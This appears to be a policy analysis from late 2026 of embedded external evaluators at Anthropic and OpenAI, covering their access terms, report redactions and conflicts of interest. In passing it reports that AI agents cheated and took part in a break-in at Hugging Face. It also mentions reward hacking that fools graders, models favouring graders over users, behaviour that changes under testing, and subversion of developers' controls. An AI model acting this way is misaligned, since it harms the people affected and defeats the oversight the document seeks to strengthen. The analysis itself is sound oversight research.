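*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, argues that external evaluators should work inside the companies. Until recently, outsiders had often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, and Apollo sees three problems with this. Some of the worst risks may arise while only the company's staff are using a model. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether monitoring covers every deployment and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. And a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

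Apollo's main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which it says no test of a final checkpoint could have caught. That is clearly true of the research model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents also took part. METR had already found in June that Sol cheated unusually often, so outsiders knew something about the tendency. But testing the model could not have revealed that OpenAI would run hacking tests without monitoring the agents' reasoning. To discover that, an evaluator would have had to ask OpenAI's staff or look at how they ran the tests.

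Training is also hard to judge from outside. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, called a rollout, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. If the model can fool the grader, it may learn to cheat, and the finished model may cheat only in situations that no outside test reproduces. An evaluator with the training records can read the high-scoring rollouts and check whether any should have failed.

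Access to earlier checkpoints also helps evaluators. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. Evaluators could not have seen that trend from the last checkpoint alone.

On 1 October, Apollo Research, in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), reduced the problem to four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make with confidence. They all concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that its developers use to align and control it or its successors. The developer should be able to claim that:

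1. training did not reward subversion;
2. strong tests and red teaming found no tendency towards it;
3. no model attempted it during internal deployment;
4. the developer would detect reasoning that led to it.

Outsiders with a good API can partly test the second claim. The third is much harder to test because confirming it takes almost complete coverage of the transcripts, although a single one can refute it. Suppose a company's logs contain ten attempts at subversion, and an evaluator reads a random share *f* of the logs and recognises any attempt on sight. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^10, which is just under 10% if the evaluator reads 1% of the logs and 89% if they read 20%. These figures don't apply if the company picks the sample, because it may not be random.

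Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, doubts that verifying claims is what the field most needs. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the companies' current claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra would rather outside investigators form their own hypotheses about risk and look for evidence, as scientists do.

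The two approaches need different kinds of access. An evaluator checking a claim needs the records that bear on it, while an investigator who doesn't yet know what is relevant needs to be able to browse, ask people questions and change direction.

Apollo Research was also arguing for work it wanted, since it had spent the previous couple of months preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

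### The promises of September 2026

Amodei made the first commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, and named METR as an example. The team would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step towards making any promise to slow down verifiable. Embedded evaluators can check a company's claim that it has paused a training run, which outsiders have to take on trust. Anthropic committed to the step without waiting for its competitors.

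OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By then, details of the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed people well beyond the field.

Neither phrase has a fixed meaning, and evaluators quickly tried to define both. On 18 September more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted every frontier company to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them examine its models, its training and oversight practices, and serious incidents. They also wanted evaluators to disclose what access they had.

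Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published its own plan, with four areas for outside assessment and seven principles. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the first area as the company's safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. It is built from specific claims that evidence can test. OpenAI expected several assessors to take different parts of this work, asking whether the evidence holds up, whether the team followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI proposed grey-box access for tests of its safeguards. The assessors' questions were ambitious, but OpenAI was already describing a set of separate assessments, which is narrower than giving outsiders an employee's access.

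### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them, because some is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and share evidence and conclusions with the public. Anthropic likens the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside banks.

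Six METR employees have equipment and workspace at Anthropic. They can use internal tools with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Matching the risk teams' access is a sensible standard, because METR can check the company's risk assessments against much of the same evidence. But if a research group doesn't tell the risk teams about something, METR may not hear of it either.

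METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and documents for its November study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland confirmed this in a letter to a House of Commons committee, but refused to give the committee the information that Anthropic had removed from METR's report (White, 2026).

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face and several other organisations. Less access may matter little to a specialist. A biologist testing whether a model can help make a pathogen probably needs a version without refusals more than the training records. But six people from one organisation have the broadest access, while the signatories of the open letter wanted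 several organisations inside each company.

Gyges argued in September, before Anthropic announced its terms, that METR was too thinly staffed to be a meaningful check on the company. Six people can read only a small part of what a frontier developer produces, but they can investigate a few questions thoroughly. A lot therefore depends on which questions they pick and how freely they can pursue them.

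Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said on the day of Anthropic's announcement that reviewers need suitable expertise as well as access, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. Solaiman also pointed out that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so a reviewer who tests only the model may miss what the complete agent can do. Embedded evaluators have an advantage here if the company lets them test its agents with the same tools and permissions that its staff give them.

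Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access.

### What OpenAI's four assessors will examine

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation gets some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what its assessment needs. These can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. The first assessments focus on training and internal use, which pre-release tests miss.

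Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. They will examine essentially the four claims Apollo published in October, so Apollo chose the questions itself. For the first stage, OpenAI offered selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. If all six people work full time, they will have about 4,000 hours, compared with 240 for the auditors in UK AISI's sandbagging game.

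METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run and read the rollouts and monitoring records. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. Of the four assessments, this comes closest to the open-ended investigation that Cotra wants, though it covers only one run. METR has also stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the two organisations have provisionally agreed that it will do so again.

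Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Much of what the public knows about a model's behaviour comes from tests like these, and outsiders can rarely judge how good they are. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the access its staff will have for six weeks from early December. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read the raw chain of thought. They can also review selected tests, safety case documents and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing, and run some of their own tests.

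Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that this looks a lot like contract work, and OpenAI's description supports that reading. The work is useful for safety, but the public will learn less from it than from an assessment written for outsiders. The arrangement is still unusual, since Charnock and colleagues, as of January, knew of no such white-box work by outsiders.

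The table compares the five arrangements. The entries on internal messages at OpenAI come from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who spoke to NPR.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Duration | "Ongoing", in Amodei's commitment | Four months | Not known | Six weeks | Not known |
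| Models and checkpoints | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased | Checkpoints from one training run | A handful of models, at least one internal-only | Internal activity of models in training |
| Training records | Amodei's commitment covers training | Selected data, results and records of changes | Rollouts and monitoring records from the same run | Many transcripts from earlier runs | Not known |
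| Internal messages | Not known | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack |
| Private talks with staff | Not known | Only with pre-approved staff, unless OpenAI is told first | Not known | None in the published terms | Not known |
| Power to set the questions | Broad role covering practices, incidents and training | Tests claims that Apollo drafted, on material OpenAI selects | Sets priorities within the run | Can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

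### The distance from "employee-like access"

Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access at OpenAI "is not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily brought in credible evaluators, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention Altman's commitment. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in that accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a partnership is much easier to arrange than giving outsiders the access of an employee.

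Critics object first to the limits on talking to staff. According to NPR, Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has pre-approved. If any other employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, so that employee can't raise a worry about a training run with Apollo without the company knowing. Von Arx, who thinks only two of the four organisations are allowed to talk to employees at all, said such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots.

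None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. A company has reasons to keep outsiders out, because messages may also contain product plans and personal matters. But the Hugging Face incident shows why evaluators want access. An evaluator who could search internal messages, or talk to whoever was around, might have connected what one OpenAI team noticed in May with the related outage in July. An evaluator restricted to approved contacts would have needed one on the right team.

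The third complaint is about scope, and Apollo itself was making it by December. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had said earlier that the terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale's researchers warned that it might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

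That warning follows from the kind of claims Apollo is testing. Apollo could show that the first claim is false by finding that part of one model's training rewarded subversion. If it found no such reward in that part, it could still conclude little about the rest of the model's training or about any other model, so the narrow scope matters most to readers when the evaluators find nothing wrong.

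OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that OpenAI was giving them deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

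The point about standards is only partly convincing. The industry hasn't agreed on any, but the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter had been public for two months, and Transluce plans to document its working conditions using a standard the Forum publishes. Altman had also set a standard in September by using the phrase "employee-like access".

The claim that access will deepen is easier to check. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they haven't settled the details. During the pilot, Transluce can ask for more access than the agreement provides. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can appeal to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

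### Google, Meta and xAI

The September letter also cited posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as calls for embedding evaluators, but it cited nobody from Meta.

Google and Meta had already taken part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, but xAI had not. Google, Meta and Musk's SpaceX also joined the December promise to the White House to hire an external auditor. An auditor can work from documents and interviews that the company arranges, so a company could keep this promise without giving anyone the access that METR has at Anthropic.

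## What evaluators are allowed to publish

Evaluators who work inside a company usually see much more than they can publish. The company keeps some control over their reports, and whether readers can check the results depends largely on how much control it keeps.

### How a company controls a report

A veto lets the company block an entire report. Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August risk report but did not use it. A right of approval gives the company almost as much power, because the evaluator cannot publish anything until the company accepts the text. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. A right of redaction lets the company remove only particular facts, and the evaluator publishes the rest.

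A company may also be able to delay a report. OpenAI's agreements with its four embedded assessors let it request delays and redact confidential information. If staff already use the model being evaluated, a delayed warning may come too late to change how they use it.

OpenAI also requires its assessors to support anything they learn in conversation with staff, either with attestation (the company's formal confirmation) or with independent proof. This helps keep rumours and misunderstandings out of reports. But if an engineer mentions that a monitor was down for a week and OpenAI doesn't confirm it, the assessor has to find records of the failure, which may lie outside the agreed access.

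METR has a right that partly offsets these controls. It explains at the top of its November study of Anthropic that it may disclose whether the company redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. Readers then know roughly how much of the argument is missing.

The parts missing from earlier reports mattered little. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had cut from its GPT-5 report: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context on an interim report to OpenAI, none of which affected the conclusions. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary, METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report*. The companies then approved the non-public evidence that METR could disclose. METR could still tell readers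 that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

| METR publication | The company's control | What readers did not get |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation (2025) | OpenAI had to approve publication | Some details, none of which affected the conclusions |
| *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) | Each company approved the release of its non-public evidence | Nothing important beyond what the report notes |
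| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment (October 2026) | Anthropic could veto or redact | Nothing |
| Study of research speed at Anthropic (November 2026) | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

An evaluator's right to disclose redactions is of little use if the company can also veto publication, because the company could then block any report that disclosed them.

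### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 1,100 working hours over eleven weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

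Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to test Anthropic's unreleased models but did see their benchmark scores. METR also used the dates when models became available to most employees, which let it put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. A study based on launch dates would have missed any progress that stayed inside the company.

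The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast that score rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it has risen since.

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
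| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 times not surprising |

At 1.9 times its old rate, Anthropic would have made as much progress in the last year as it previously made in almost two. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Changing the assumed distribution moves the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than the interval, especially at the lower end.

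METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the recent pace look unusually fast. However, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump.

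The overall judgement of "around twice" also drew on evidence other than benchmarks, and not everyone on METR's team agreed. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether an answer is right. METR is uncertain how far the gains carry over to less clearly defined work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. On that guess, progress without AI's help would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate, compared with 1.9 times in the main estimate. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had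 no consensus on how much AI had contributed.

In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were right, overall progress could have sped up much less. For example, if half the time on a project went into work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half into waiting for training runs that AI can't shorten, the project would take 54% of its former time, an overall speedup of about 1.8 times.

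METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be METR's most important finding for anyone planning ahead, but it is also one of the hardest to check.

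### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Bot Mutiny notes that METR listed these in a table of what it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

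Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure what to conclude from it. That makes its absence a bigger problem, because other experts might have read it differently.

Cotra had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could form their own view on difficult scientific questions and tell a competent evaluator from one that was too friendly to the company. Cotra thought METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this, since a careful reader could interpret the events about as well as Cotra could. Readers of the November study can't judge its central finding for themselves in this way.

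Anthropic has a better case for secrecy here than it would have in a study of its safeguards. Cotra points out that companies learn about one another's work mainly from public documents, because sharing it privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Competitors can copy a safety practice from a report on how a company monitors its agents, but they can also copy what made research faster if a report describes it exactly, and that could shorten the time everyone has to prepare for more capable models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, used this argument to defend the redactions, while admitting that they made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa takes these remarks from an Associated Press report.

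Little suggests that Anthropic used the redactions to make itself look better. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, and published a faster rate than Anthropic had given the public in August. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement carries some weight because Anthropic's leaders can see the evidence, though a company may not mind a report that its research is going unusually fast.

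Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Redaction marks would not show this limit, because METR had not yet reached a conclusion that could be redacted. METR disclosed the change, but it also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. That risk gives an evaluator a reason to complain less than it should.

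### Which terms applied

The right to redact "any non-public information" in the November study looks much broader than the terms Anthropic had announced on 15 October, three weeks before METR published. Those terms give Anthropic no veto over METR's reports and let it require only narrow redactions. Nearly everything METR learned inside the company was non-public, so the right covered almost all of the study's evidence.

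The new terms did not immediately replace the old ones. The October review of Anthropic's misalignment section appeared after the announcement, yet Anthropic still had a veto over it. The November study also appeared after the announcement but probably ran under an older agreement, since METR had started work two months before the announcement and mentioned an "unpaid agreement for AI R&D assessment" in its summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation on 1 September.

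This doesn't prove that the older agreement governed the study. If the October terms did apply, what Anthropic considers a narrow redaction can cover most of the best evidence. Otherwise, METR's first project entirely under the October terms will be a better test of them.

### The two versions of the August risk report

METR's access also let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

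METR used the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two and Anthropic suspected the true figure was lower. But the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in these estimates. Readers of the public version would have thought Anthropic was confident that research had not yet doubled in speed, when it privately considered this a close call.

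The difference affects how to interpret Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the study of research speed, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These conclusions are compatible, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. Readers of the public sentence had no reason to suspect that the warning might already be due.

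An outsider could not have noticed this without the private version. Companies can also leave evidence out of their own reports without redacting anything. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. But the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic had good reason to leave this material out. The right to disclose redactions helps little in such cases, because the evidence was never in the report.

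Anthropic did summarise the survey, but METR (2026) found in its original review that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. Based on the published evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

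METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and wrote an updated review to match, but it advised readers to use the original review. The updated review alone would have hidden how weak the first version of the report was.

Redaction doesn't have to cause this much trouble. In October 2025, METR reviewed the redactions in Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk. It found that they were accurately marked in the text and that, on balance, Anthropic's public reasons justified them. Readers could see where material was missing, and an outsider who had seen more of the evidence than they had was able to assess the reasons for removing it.

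### The request from Parliament

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the complete METR study. Anthropic had a week to hand it over or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic refused on 4 December. In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote that the omitted information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, called them serious, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. White described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess, but gave the same reason for all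 the redactions and did not address them individually.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. The letter narrowed the request to a confidential copy and set a deadline of 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee that has to judge the risks to the country. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier companies put competition ahead of public safety.

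The narrower request is much harder to refuse for the reasons White gave. Competitors would learn nothing from a copy that stayed confidential, and Anthropic had already shown the same evidence to outsiders at METR. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, since every additional reader adds risk and a parliamentary committee is not set up to protect AI companies' secrets. It could reduce that risk by letting a few members or a technical adviser read the study without keeping a copy.

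The committee might still struggle to interpret evidence that METR's own team disagreed about, but it could check simpler things, such as whether the redacted passages contain trade secrets and whether Anthropic could have explained any of them more fully. The public can see from METR's table what kinds of evidence are missing, but only someone who has read the redacted passages can judge whether Anthropic needed to remove them.

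## Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the evaluator

METR acknowledged in November that it might lose future access if it criticised Anthropic's redactions, although Anthropic had not paid it for the study. Even an unpaid evaluator can depend on a company for access, have personal ties to its staff, or hope to do business with it later. A rule against one kind of dependence, such as payment, may not address the others.

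### How METR, Accenture and Goodfire depend on the companies

METR relies on donations from foundations, pooled funds and individuals, including some from the trading firm Jane Street. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from the staff of frontier developers, but it uses a lot of free tokens from the companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In the November study, the free tokens went mostly to data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny. If a company stopped supplying tokens, METR could ask its donors to pay for them. Donors can't supply Anthropic's training records, so METR's dependence on companies for access is more serious than its dependence on them for tokens.

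METR also has personal ties to the companies. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one of the evaluators on the November study was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this. It could still truthfully answer "No" to the employment question on the checklist for AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, because the question covers only jobs held during the evaluation. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Another METR researcher had recently left OpenAI before working on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI.

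Nothing here shows that anyone softened a finding, and the November study put Anthropic's progress above the company's public figure. But METR's conflict policy sets a stricter test than AEF-1. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have materially less trust in the assessment. Many reasonable people would if they knew that an evaluator hoped to work at the company.

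In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects more broadly that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies and their investors had similar ties to the groups checking them. The comparison is less damaging to METR than it sounds, because METR has many donors and could survive losing one, whereas only Anthropic can give it access to the company. But donors with similar views may still influence which risks evaluators study.

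Accenture has a much plainer commercial interest. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Nine months later, Accenture also became an evaluator of Claude. Under the deal described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

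Anthropic announced this on 18 September, the day the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter. The letter says embedded evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with frontier companies. Accenture has such business, and a damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales.

The letter rules out payment that depends on the findings, but not other fees. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation. This is reasonable, since otherwise only organisations with generous donors could afford to evaluate models. Fees become a problem when the company paying them can also replace an evaluator whose results it dislikes.

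Goodfire has ties to both OpenAI and its main competitor, Anthropic. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Sam Altman spoke to Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the security breaches that OpenAI's AI had caused. Goodfire had been valued at $1.25 billion in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

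Mowshowitz reports that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. That is a good sign, but a start-up still has reason to please a company that has considered paying four times its last valuation. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman notes that American heart associations go further when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

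| | METR | Accenture | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Donations, plus free tokens from AI companies | At least $1 billion each from Anthropic and Accenture to build capacity | Investors, who have included Anthropic |
| Continued access | At each company's discretion | At Anthropic's discretion | At OpenAI's discretion |
| Personal ties | Staff from AI companies; one evaluator in job talks with Anthropic | Not known | At least one former OpenAI researcher |
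| Future business | Little, because it refuses the companies' money | Helps its clients adopt Claude | Possible sale or partnership with OpenAI |

### Pressure on the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 shows how dependence on access can affect an evaluator that takes no money. METR negotiated terms with the four companies, with help from the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026). The companies controlled which evidence from their private reports METR could publish, but had no editorial control over its conclusions.

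A company could also withdraw silently. This probably made it easier to recruit four competitors, since none of them risked bad publicity for leaving. But readers can't tell whether a company missing from the report refused to take part, left partway through or was never invited. If companies withdraw when they expect bad results, the report will make the industry look safer than it is.

METR also admitted to withholding some claims that would have been unflattering to the companies. Readers could not have learned this from the redactions, because a company doesn't need to remove a claim that the evaluator never made. METR's assurance about the redactions was accurate, but it did not cover the claims METR itself had withheld.

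METR deserves credit for the admission, which few organisations would have volunteered. It also persuaded four competitors to take part, and with stricter terms it might have persuaded none. But an evaluator that needs all four companies to return for the next report has a reason to be lenient with each. If METR listed the subjects of the claims it withheld, as it later did for Anthropic's redactions, readers would at least know where to be cautious.

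### Whether METR can be a check on Anthropic

Gyges argued in September 2026 that METR had too few people to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR's website lists 27 technical staff. Six METR employees now work at Anthropic, while others are preparing assessments of OpenAI's training and monitoring. If Anthropic misled METR about something outside the questions it had chosen, METR might well not notice.

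METR could reply that it doesn't need to read everything. A tax authority audits a small share of returns, and people still declare income they could have hidden, because they don't know which returns it will pick. Six people who are allowed to open any record could deter a lot of careless or dishonest reporting, but only if they choose the records themselves and the company can't predict their choices.

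METR's record is stronger evidence against the concern that evaluators soften their criticism to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic gave METR much broader access within months of METR's harsh review of the February risk report. METR then raised doubts about the early warning threshold too. An evaluator that only wanted to keep its access would probably have avoided both criticisms.

Gyges is still right if a check means someone who can stop the company. METR can't delay a release, demand a document or impose a penalty, and it has never claimed to be Anthropic's auditor. It can embarrass Anthropic, which may be enough when customers, investors or legislators are paying attention. METR will be least effective when Anthropic is under the most pressure to release a model, because Anthropic will then have the most to gain from ignoring it.

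### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who also work on site, read confidential records and talk to staff. But a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, appoints its own examiners. They can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The office can order changes, impose fines and remove managers. By contrast, METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and if an Anthropic employee declines to answer a question, METR can only report the refusal.

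METR does have one advantage over a bank examiner, in that it can publish its conclusions about Anthropic. Examination reports on individual banks are confidential, so depositors rarely learn what the examiners thought.

Banks also pay for their own supervision, through fees that the regulator sets. This shows that an evaluator can take money from the companies it examines if they can't choose their examiner or set its fees. The arrangement is much weaker when they can choose. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to another regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, by changing its bank's legal status. That office also depended on fees and had a reputation for being lenient. Congress abolished it after the financial crisis.

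Legal power doesn't guarantee independence either. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. Staff told Beim that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and one said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Capture means a regulator comes to see matters as the regulated company does. The supervisors had secure jobs and legal authority, but working beside bankers every day still affected them.

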